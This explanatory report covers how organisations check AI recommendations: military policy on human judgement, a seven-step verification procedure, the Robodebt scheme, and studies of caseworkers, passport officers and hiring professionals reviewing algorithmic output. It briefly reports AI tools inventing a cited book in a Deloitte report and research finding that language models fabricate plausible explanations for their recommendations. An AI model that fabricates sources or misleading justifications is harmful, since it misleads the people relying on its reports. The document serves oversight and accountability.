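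### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. Trump argues that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy", while competitors fielded autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum therefore requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

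Others in the government have made the same case. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in September, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). He was announcing a command for autonomous warfare, which the Pentagon wants in initial operation by October 2027. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months, which is at least a good reason for the yearly review.

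The argument is strongest where an attack comes faster than a person can assess it. But the 2023 text already exempts from senior review certain weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks. The exemption applies only if an operator supervises the weapons and they select only materiel targets (equipment, not people). Speed is a weaker reason to loosen the rules for a planned strike on a building, where there is usually time to assess the target.

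NSPM-11 still requires AI systems to be controllable and keeps commanders accountable. But it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person who watches the system and steps in when something goes wrong would satisfy that definition without approving anything in advance. The clause that orders the update refers to the chain of command and operational authorities, but does not mention human judgement. The department could comply with that clause and either keep the 2023 standard or weaken it.

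Another clause, which may matter more to the brigade headquarters, requires a governance policy for AI in national security systems, also within 90 days. That policy is to match M-25-21 as far as appropriate. M-25-21 has rules on operator training and human oversight that apply whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. A military version of these rules could cover the targeting tool that the directive appears to miss.

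A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, objected in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then restrict American use of their bases and airspace. An adversary could deliberately cause such an incident by manipulating a system that the military had fielded too quickly. The first of Gallego's six questions was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". The last was which staff the department had assigned to civilian harm. An inspector general's review had found in May that the department's civilian-harm programme had lost personnel and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

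Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, is less worried. He told NOTUS that the current version was written to adapt to new technology and that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. This is a fair answer to concerns about weapons that malfunction, but it is less reassuring for the headquarters officer, whose software may work as designed and still list the wrong building because its data are old.

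### The position in December 2026

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. By early December there was no public report of a revised directive. Two weeks after the deadline, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 text as the rule in force. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets dates for the new command, including guidance to the joint force by 4 December, but mentions no new directive.

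If a defence organisation has published no rule on human judgement, that is weaker evidence that no rule exists than it would be for a civil agency. The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it, and although the document is unclassified, the public cannot read it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes from it. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person would then no longer have to start an action but could stop it. The doctrine also states that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide those guidelines.

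Anyone who sets up a checking role in a US command should therefore get the current version of both documents through official channels. They can request the directive from the office of the under secretary of defense for policy, which oversees it.

### What Congress may add

*NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the basic case for a statute, which is that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Congress usually puts such provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law it passes every year.

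The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft keeps the familiar phrase but shifts the duty from how a system is designed to what personnel do. A well-designed screen that operators routinely click past might meet the directive's design standard but would fall short of the draft's requirement.

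The draft also lists what the systems must provide:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or terminate
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

The records would help a checker most, since they could show why the software put a building on the list, and they would also help an auditor later. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September that complex systems can make it hard to reconstruct how a particular recommendation came about. At the same hearing, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, warned that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

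NOTUS reports that the Senate draft would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This rule would cover planning software, but the draft does not specify what the judgement consists of. The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

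None of this is law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the status of the bills in mid-November. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate has not taken up its own since a procedural vote failed that month. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise, and if Congress does not pass one before 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The human-judgement clauses would probably return in that case, because they largely follow a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee when Democrats take over the Senate.

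The fiscal 2026 act, which is law, mostly affects people less directly involved in targeting. The Institute for Law & AI lists a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard framework for assessing the models the department uses among the act's most notable AI provisions. Neither provision specifies how an officer should check a nominated target.

### How allies phrase the requirement

The most useful international text for a checker is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed. Under its training clause, states should train the people who use military AI, and those who approve its use, well enough to understand what a system can and cannot do, make judgements about it that fit the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration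 counts decision-support systems as military AI, so the clause covers both the officer who uses one in a brigade headquarters and the commander who approves its use. Each state decides how much training is enough.

Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand, so the requirement is about as flexible as the American phrase. The policy's general principles go a little further by calling for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life, so a British officer can reasonably ask to see those means in writing.

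NATO's 2021 principles are close to the Pentagon's ethical principles. They use the same words about appropriate judgement and care, and add "appropriate human-machine interaction". Australia's 2019 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons took another approach, describing control as a chain of measures from design and testing, through training and rules of engagement, to review after an operation. This approach is realistic about where errors start, and it somewhat reduces the burden on the last person in the chain. It also carries the risk that Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring example, that each overseer could leave the work to another.

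### A Pentagon rule that does name the check

The Pentagon has set specific rules for using AI to write its software, in an instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software" that has been in force since 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes the requirements, and the table compares them with those of the weapons directive.

| Point | Directive 3000.09 | Software instruction |
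|---|---|---|
| What people judge | The use of force | Code that AI has written or suggested |
| Status of the AI's output | Not specified | "Unverified input" |
| What a person must do | Exercise "appropriate levels" of judgement | Review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions |
| When | Not fixed; may be well before an engagement | Before the code joins the codebase |
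| What reviewers look for | Left to training, doctrine and procedures | Security flaws, safety implications, logical errors, subtle bugs, licence problems, faulty security controls |
| Record | Technology and data sources that personnel can audit | Models, versions and significant datasets used |

"Unverified input" is the most important entry. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the code, whereas with a ranked list of targets the burden tends to fall on whoever doubts the list. The software instruction also gives reviewers a list of things to look for, so they know when they have finished. An operator told to exercise appropriate judgement has no such list unless the unit's procedures provide one.

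Some of the difference is justified. Code doesn't change while people examine it, and they can rerun a test, but a rocket launcher may drive away during the check. A rule that suits a planned strike could also get a crew killed in air defence. These are reasons to write separate procedures for urgent and planned engagements, but not to leave planned ones without a list. A headquarters could adopt the same form by treating each AI-nominated target as unverified until a named person has checked specified points.

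Until someone writes such a rule, neither the instruction nor, on the narrow reading, the directive requires anyone to check the entry when the brigade's targeting software puts a building on its list. Yet if developers use AI to change a safety-critical part of that software, a person has to review and approve the change.

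## Checking a recommendation: data, context and mission fit

An organisation that treats AI recommendations as unverified has to decide what its checkers verify and in what order. None of the civil or military rules described earlier sets out a full sequence. The sequence in the table starts with a question that can end a check within a minute and leaves most of the questions that need judgement until later.

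| Step | What the checker looks at | What stops the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approved use | The system's written approval and the decision at hand | The approval does not cover this decision, group of people or setting |
| 2. Provisional view | The source records, before the system's score or reasons | The checker cannot get at the records, so cannot form a view |
| 3. Data | Identity match, date, source, gaps and units | An input is wrong, out of date or unconfirmed, or measures something other than what the decision needs |
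| 4. Context | Notes, calls, orders and events that the system did not receive | A fact from outside the system would change the result |
| 5. Mission fit | Purpose, legal authority and the consequences of an error | The action serves the wrong aim, lacks a legal basis, or risks more harm than the evidence justifies |
| 6. Decision | The provisional view next to the recommendation | The two differ and the checker cannot explain why |
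| 7. Reason | The checker's own note | The checker cannot give a reason that points to a source record |

### How the steps work

Step 1 is quick if the agency has written down what the system is for. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) advise military commanders to ask how well defined a system's scope is before they use it. They worry most about all-purpose chatbots, because operators are likely to use them for untested tasks. For example, a caseworker can ask a chatbot whether to stop a payment and get an answer, whereas a fraud-scoring system only produces a score.

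To form the provisional view, the caseworker reads the claim and the wage records and notes what they would conclude without the system. One line is enough, such as "declared earnings match the payslips on file". They already know the software flagged the claim, because it is in the queue, but they do not need to see the score or the reasons yet. A later section covers the evidence that judging first helps.

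In the data check, the caseworker confirms that the records belong to the claimant, using a date of birth or reference number as well as a name. The caseworker also checks when each figure was recorded, what period it describes and where it came from, since a wage confirmed by the employer is better evidence than one estimated by software. Missing data is easy to mistake for a zero. Probasco and colleagues point out that military units with poor communications may not transmit their status accurately, so a unit that reports no breakdowns may have had some it could not report. Figures must also be in the form the decision needs, such as gross or net pay, miles or kilometres, and weekly or yearly amounts.

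The context check is harder to write as a checklist. The caseworker has to look outside the system, in call notes and recent letters, and a supply officer has to look at the unit's current orders. It helps to ask what has changed since the newest record.

Checking mission fit includes comparing the two possible errors. If a fraud flag is wrong, an unnecessary inquiry takes a few hours of the agency's time and causes the claimant some worry, but suspending payment can make the claimant lose their home. The same evidence may therefore justify an inquiry but not a suspension.

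The outcome of the check depends on which step failed. A data fault is usually a reason to send the recommendation back, and a new fact about the case is a reason to amend or reject it. Doubts about legal authority should go to someone who can settle them, which a caseworker usually can't. If the checker's provisional view differs from the recommendation and nobody can explain why, the checker should not accept the recommendation, but should not assume that the system is wrong either. It may have used a payroll record that the checker missed.

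### Robodebt: a correct total and a false debt

Robodebt was a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to recover supposed benefit overpayments. It used rule-based automation, not machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the official inquiry describing it as a set of business rules that could not move outside defined actions. It was therefore easier to check than most AI systems, because anyone with access to the rules could work out what the software would do.

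The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) explained the scheme's method in its overview, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length. The department compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with what people had declared while on benefit, and asked those people to explain any discrepancy online. If they did not respond or could not explain it, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the entire financial year. The law, however, based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

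Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses the job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. Australia's financial year starts in July, so the employer reports a single total of A$26,000.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings declared to the department | Not required | A$0 |
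| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared income | None | A$13,000 in total |

The A$13,000 is income, not yet a debt. To calculate the debt, the system would compare the average income for each fortnight with the amount the person could earn before their benefit fell. It would treat the difference in benefit as an overpayment and could add a 10% penalty.

A caseworker who followed the seven steps would have doubts at step 2, because the file would show that the claim began after a job ended. Step 3 would catch the error. The tax record is about the right person, comes from the employer and is correct to the dollar, but it has the wrong unit, because a yearly total can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Someone who earned A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights and declared none of it while on benefit would have the same total, and in that case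 the undeclared A$13,000 would be real. The caseworker can't distinguish these two people by studying the discrepancy.

The caseworker therefore has to send the case back for payslips or employment dates. If the last payslip is from December, they reject the debt. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, even averaging would have produced the right answer: A$2,000 for each fortnight worked and nothing afterwards. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

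Averaging can be legitimate when other evidence supports it. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* gives the example of a recipient who confirms that they received a regular income throughout the period. The department had seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement. In 2014 its own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. That figure does not show how large the differences were, but it should have stopped anyone from treating an averaged debt as correct until someone had checked it.

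Robodebt also failed on mission fit. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with it. The benefit was meant to support people in the periods when they needed it, but averaging treated them as though they had been earning in those periods. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but the Commission estimated that the scheme had a net cost of A$565 million. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who were caught up in the scheme and died by suicide.

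### What happened to human review

Before Robodebt, a discrepancy with tax data only started a review. Each year compliance officers examined about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle it, required the employer to provide more specific payment information. These checks cover much of steps 2 to 4. In the example, a call to the employer would probably have ended the case.

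Under Robodebt the tax figure became the main evidence, although neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. Recipients had to disprove it, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The predicted savings depended on handling most cases online with little or no staff involvement, so the department left the compliance division's phone number off its letters. After September 2016 it sent 20,000 notifications a week, which equalled the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

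A person with the file open could have spotted some of the faults that followed. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. When it failed to match employers' names, it could count the same earnings twice.

The department also treated a failure to respond as evidence. About 60% of the people in its 2015 pilots did not respond when it tried to contact them, and some had probably moved, since the debts went back years. Others confirmed the correct annual total online without being warned that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of those subject to the online system, had debts based on averaging.

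IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who summed up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That is right about the online system, but other versions of the scheme did involve people. In the manual programme of 2015, staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax figure when a recipient did not respond. In 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations. Some of those debts may have been correct, but the extra step did not make officers find evidence of fortnightly earnings before averaging.

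Staff recognised the problem but could not reach anyone willing to stop it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, became concerned that the process could not identify all the information needed to investigate a discrepancy. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and a compliance help desk, then her director, and in January 2017 she emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. The Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. Riotact (2023) quotes a former employee who told the Commission that colleagues at one service centre had seen "from day one" that averaging was unfair and inaccurate.

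Later reviews did not help much either. Luke Baker, who reviewed contested decisions until 2017, told the Commission that staff had no training in reviewing averaged debts, according to The QLDR's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*. The debt team had previously supplied an explanation with each debt, but under Robodebt these explanations were missing. When an appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove them, the department dealt with those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised that they could not stand without further evidence. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

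Economic Justice Australia, a welfare-law organisation, proposed to a Senate committee that income matching should only ever be a starting point that leads a compliance officer to investigate further (reproduced in barnoldlaw, 2022). Under this rule, a high fraud score can justify opening a file but can't serve as evidence for what the caseworker concludes from it.

### An invented defence example: good data, wrong quarter

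In Robodebt, checking the data was enough to expose the error. But a recommendation can pass that check and still be wrong, as in the following hypothetical example.

The battalion with the gearbox forecast has 70 vehicles. In barracks, each covers about 400 km a month, so the fleet covers about 84,000 km a quarter. One gearbox fails for every 6,000 km, so the software recommends ordering 14. Its forecast has been within two of the actual number in each of the past eight quarters. The battalion has just received orders to deploy, and its vehicles will each cover about 1,200 km a month.

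The supply officer starts with the approval, which covers "quarterly parts orders" and does not mention deployment, so the recommendation passes step 1. At step 2, the officer forms a provisional view from the mileage and repair records and expects about fifteen failures. This matches the recommendation, but the agreement is worth much less because the officer used the same records as the software and made the same assumption about how far the vehicles will drive.

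The data also pass the check. The serial numbers match the battalion's vehicles, the mileage readings are a day old, the stock count is right, and every distance is in kilometres.

The context check fails because the deployment order is on a separate network that the forecasting software cannot access. The fleet is due to cover 252,000 km in the quarter. Even if gearboxes keep failing at the same rate, it will need 42 replacement gearboxes.

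The recommendation also fails the check for mission fit. The software sets order quantities to keep storage costs down, which is reasonable in barracks, where a vehicle without a gearbox misses some training. On operations, a shortage of 28 gearboxes could put 40% of the fleet out of use. Ordering 28 too many would do much less harm, wasting money and cargo space.

The best course is to send the forecast back to be rerun with the planned distances. Simply replacing 14 with 42 would ignore heat, dust and heavier loads, which could make gearboxes fail sooner. If the software has few records from past deployments, though, the new run may do little more than multiply the original figure by three. Probasco and colleagues argue that where observations are scarce, AI is less valuable than traditional analysis by people who understand the context, which here probably means mechanics who have deployed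 before. The commander also has to decide how much cargo space to give to gearboxes. If the shipping deadline is today, the officer can amend the order to a minimum of 42 and escalate the remaining questions.

Probasco and colleagues call this kind of failure a context shift, in which a system is used in conditions that differ meaningfully from those in its training data. They cite models of shopping, traffic and supply chains that began to fail in 2020 when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also suggest that a system can describe what happened in past cases with the same indicators instead of displaying a prediction, which would have helped the supply officer. "Over the past eight quarters in barracks, this fleet needed about fourteen gearboxes a quarter" contains the same information as the forecast, but an officer with deployment orders would see the problem at once.

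### When the output is generated text

A checker has one claim to test when an AI system produces a score, but may have hundreds when it produces a report or case summary. Fluent writing also makes it hard to tell which of those claims have any support.

In July 2025 the consultancy Deloitte completed a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the system that runs a welfare compliance scheme. The report cited a book that did not exist. Fortune (2025) reports that a researcher, Chris Rudge, immediately suspected AI had invented the book because its supposed author, Lisa Burton Crawford, is a professor of public and constitutional law and the title was outside her field.

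The client seems to have learned of the errors from the press. In an email that DEWR has released, a deputy secretary forwards a journalist's enquiry about them and asks Deloitte to respond by the end of the day. Deloitte then produced a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a set of tools based on GPT-4o. The original had not mentioned this, according to BusinessNow. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department in October, and CFO Dive reports that it refunded over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000. The web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that another version replaced the corrected one in February 2026.

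Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's substance, findings or recommendations. That may be true, but the only way to find out is to trace each finding to its evidence, and it seems nobody had done this thoroughly before publication. Rudge caught the invented book through specialist knowledge that most checkers lack, but a search of a library catalogue would also have caught it.

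The checker has to open the cited sources, because a source may not exist, may not support the claim, or may be an outdated version of a rule. In a long report, the checker can start with the citations behind each finding and each statement of law, then sample the rest. One invented source is a good reason to send the whole document back, because whoever produced the document evidently did not check every citation.

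Assumptions are harder to find because a true sentence can imply them. Suppose an AI system summarises the file of the claimant in the Robodebt example and writes, "The claimant earned A$26,000 in the year in which they received benefit." This is true, but a reader will probably conclude that the person worked and claimed at the same time. The caseworker should ask what else would have to be true for the debt to follow. Some of the earnings would have to fall in the fortnights when the claimant received benefit, and the summary gives no evidence that they did.

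A caseworker can't find an omission by reading the summary alone. They have to start with the file, list the facts that could change the decision, such as the job's end date and last week's phone call, and then check whether the summary includes them. Someone who reads the summary first will tend to check only what it mentions, so the provisional view matters even more for text than for scores.

Asking the model to justify what it wrote does not replace checking it. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that language models can fabricate reasons for their recommendations, and that these reasons tend to match what users expect rather than how the model reached its answer. They also cite evidence that such explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. That research is from 2023, so current systems may well invent less, but a reader still has to search for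 a title to find out whether it is real.

### The record of reasons

The checker's note should let another person follow the decision without asking the checker about it. It needs to identify the recommendation and the system version, list the source records the checker opened, give the provisional view and the result, and state the reason in a sentence or two.

In the Robodebt example, a useful note would be: "Rejected. Tax total of A$26,000 is correct, but payslips end in December and the claim began in January. No earnings in the benefit fortnights." An appeals officer can check each part of this, and a system monitor who reads fifty similar notes will realise that the averaging rule is at fault. The appeals officer would learn almost nothing from "Reviewed file, do not agree with debt".

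Accepted recommendations also need a written reason. They are the ones that lead to a letter, a suspended payment or a strike, so errors in them do the most direct harm. A note such as "Accepted for inquiry. March payslips show A$1,400 that the claim form omits" takes little longer than a click, and the checker can't write it without opening the payslips.

Darapaneni and colleagues use the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data to the recommendation, the decision, the action and its effects. Automatic logs can cover most of this chain, but the checker has to supply the reason for agreeing.

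Robodebt lacked such a record. Recipients could not understand how the department had calculated their debts because the notices did not explain it, and Baker had no explanation to review. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia's public service develop standards for documenting important decisions and discussions, and that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent experts to examine. The second recommendation would also help checkers, because a caseworker who knows that the software averages annual income knows what to look for.

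### Signs of a nominal check

A check can have a named person, a form and a signature and still examine nothing. Some signs are visible in the records, and others become clear from watching people work:

- The checker reads only the system's own summary of the case and never opens a source record.
- The form asks for a reason when the checker rejects a recommendation but not when they accept it.
- The same phrase appears as the reason in case after case.
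- Checkers never send anything back, or have nowhere to send it.
- The organisation counts a missing reply from the person affected as confirmation.
- Managers correct the cases that people complain about and leave the rule that caused them unchanged.
- The checker cannot say what would have led them to reject the recommendation.

A form that requires a reason only for rejecting a recommendation is especially harmful because it makes agreement easier. A caseworker with forty flags to clear can accept each one with a click but has to write a paragraph to reject it. The agency can easily remove this incentive by asking for a reason of the same length in both cases.

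None of these signs proves that the decisions are wrong. Repeated phrases may only mean that many cases are alike, and a checker who seldom sends anything back may be working with an unusually good system. A manager can look further by taking ten accepted recommendations and asking a colleague who has not seen them to reconstruct each decision from the note and the source records. If the colleague cannot reconstruct most of them, at least the notes are inadequate, and the manager should find out whether the checkers opened the records. If they did not, one likely reason is that they had too little time.

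## How many errors civilian checkers catch

Checkers who have enough time and open the right records may still miss an error, and how often they do depends heavily on the task. At a child-welfare hotline, staff rejected 43% of the alerts caused by a software fault. Passport officers did no better than untrained people when looking for a matching face in a list from recognition software. In one large hiring experiment, participants followed a biased system's advice almost completely. In another, they mostly ignored the advice, but the bias still affected their choices.

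### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives most calls a risk score from 1 to 20, using public records about the family. If the score for a child's risk of having to leave home reaches 18, the software marks the call for mandatory investigation. Staff then need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

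*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what staff did when some of these scores were wrong. A fault had made database queries return zeros, so the calculation could miss a family's past contact with the welfare system. The researchers worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the displayed score and the decision. Their data cover 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017, including some from before the tool was in use. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

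Staff investigated 66% of all the calls that the software marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it marked by mistake, so they caught 43% of the mistakes. Their false rejection rate, the share of correctly marked calls they turned down, must have been below 34%, because they turned down 34% of all marked calls and a larger share of the wrongly marked ones. They therefore did better than if they had turned down calls at random, though perhaps not by much.

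Staff were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. After visiting the families, investigators accepted more than half of the underscored cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. Staff had apparently heard or read something that the score left out. Scores that were too high showed no such clear difference, except at the top of the scale.

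In this study, a score is wrong if it differs from what the tool would have calculated with correct data, but the corrected score is still only a forecast. A child with a corrected score of 12 may have needed a visit anyway, so some of the decisions counted as missed errors were probably good ones.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar score with a sample of 4,681. In the US county studied, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. The teams could consult the score for a randomly chosen part of the sample. Children in that part had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

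The teams did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that the score led them to look at information it did not include, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the score would have done alone. This estimate depends on modelling because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which decisions were based on the score alone.

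The trial does not report what share of errors the teams caught. The teams consulted the score voluntarily, as one piece of evidence among several, which is different from approving or rejecting a proposed action. The result is a good reason to give caseworkers a score while they are still forming a view, but a weaker reason to ask them to sign off on what the score implies.

### Faces in an automated search

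The Australian Passport Office uses face-recognition software to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The software lists the most similar photographs in the database, and an officer decides whether any of them shows the applicant. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) recreated this task with real passport photographs. Each list contained eight faces, and half the lists included a true match.

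In the first experiment, 36 students had to pick the matching face or say that there was none. They were right on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. The second experiment tested 24 passport officers who used the software in their daily work and had an average of eight years in the job. They did no better than 48 untrained people. Seven specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

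The group had only seven people, who differed from the officers in selection, training and time spent comparing faces. The study can't separate the effects of these differences, but years in the job alone do not seem to help. In an earlier test, reported in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to length of experience or training.

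The search task is much harder than an ordinary comparison of two pictures. For adults, the matching photographs were almost ten years apart on average, and the software had picked the other faces from more than a million because they looked similar. By comparison, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites error rates of up to 20% for high-quality photographs taken in even lighting. Newer software might not make the officer's task easier, because it may also find closer lookalikes.

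White and colleagues estimate that human checking could cut the whole system's accuracy to about half of the software's benchmark result. In that benchmark, which used police photographs, the software put the right person among its top eight in about 90% of searches. The estimate is rough because true matches are very rare in live passport work. Officers who almost never see one may answer "no match" more readily, which would let more fraud through but raise fewer false alarms.

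### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a system that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). It first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan to repay. It used the results to train AI systems that predicted who would do well. The "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while the other used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

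The researchers then asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Participants earned more if they picked people who had completed more sums or repaid more money. 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the discriminatory one. In the instructions, the researchers told participants which version they had and warned the last group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

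Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the AI. They followed the fair version no more often than the discriminatory one. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab's summary of the study, highlights this second finding, which is accurate but easy to misread because participants did not follow either version much.

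They would have earned more if they had:

| | Banking: average repaid on a loan of 100 | Hiring: average sums completed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Participants with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| The fair AI's own choices | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Participants with the discriminatory AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| The discriminatory AI's own choices | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and neither version improved their results. The AI's lead may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers trained it on the same 528 applicants and did not keep a separate test set. But participants could not have known that, and their behaviour looks more like algorithm aversion than automation bias.

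The AI's influence was weak but still enough to spread the discrimination. Without AI, a woman paired with a man had about a 54% chance of selection, other things being equal. The discriminatory AI pushed choices towards men and Germans. According to the study's detailed results, the gender effect cancelled the earlier preference for women overall and reversed it among male participants, whereas the summary reports a new bias against women. Both report a shift towards men, but the study shows the size of that shift only in charts.

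Participants also had their own biases. Without AI, they were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country than one from their own. The fair AI removed the overall gender preference but left German participants' bias against Italians unchanged. Participants' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it. A fair recommendation therefore does not guarantee a fair decision if the reviewer can override it for any reason.

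The professionals rated the two versions as equally fair, despite the warning, and those who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow its recommendations. An agency will therefore learn little about whether its caseworkers depend too much on a fraud score by asking them.

In follow-up interviews, 13 participants discussed how they would handle such advice at work. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override it and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They found the set-up relevant to real work but objected to the format of the recommendations and the choice of applicant characteristics (recruiters do not usually choose people based on income, age and likely speed at adding numbers).

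#### When participants followed the bias almost exactly

A University of Washington study, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), found much stronger reliance on AI. It analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people in the United States, recruited online. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men, two were men from one other racial group, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so a sensible choice of three always included two candidates from one group and one from the other.

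The recommendations were simulated. In the moderate condition, they reproduced the racial preferences that three language models had shown when they ranked CVs, or reversed them. In the severe condition, they favoured one group every time. The results for well-paid jobs were:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
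| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | Equal treatment | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that when the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. Wilson comments, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." When the bias was severe, participants resisted it a little but still followed the AI in about nine in ten choices.

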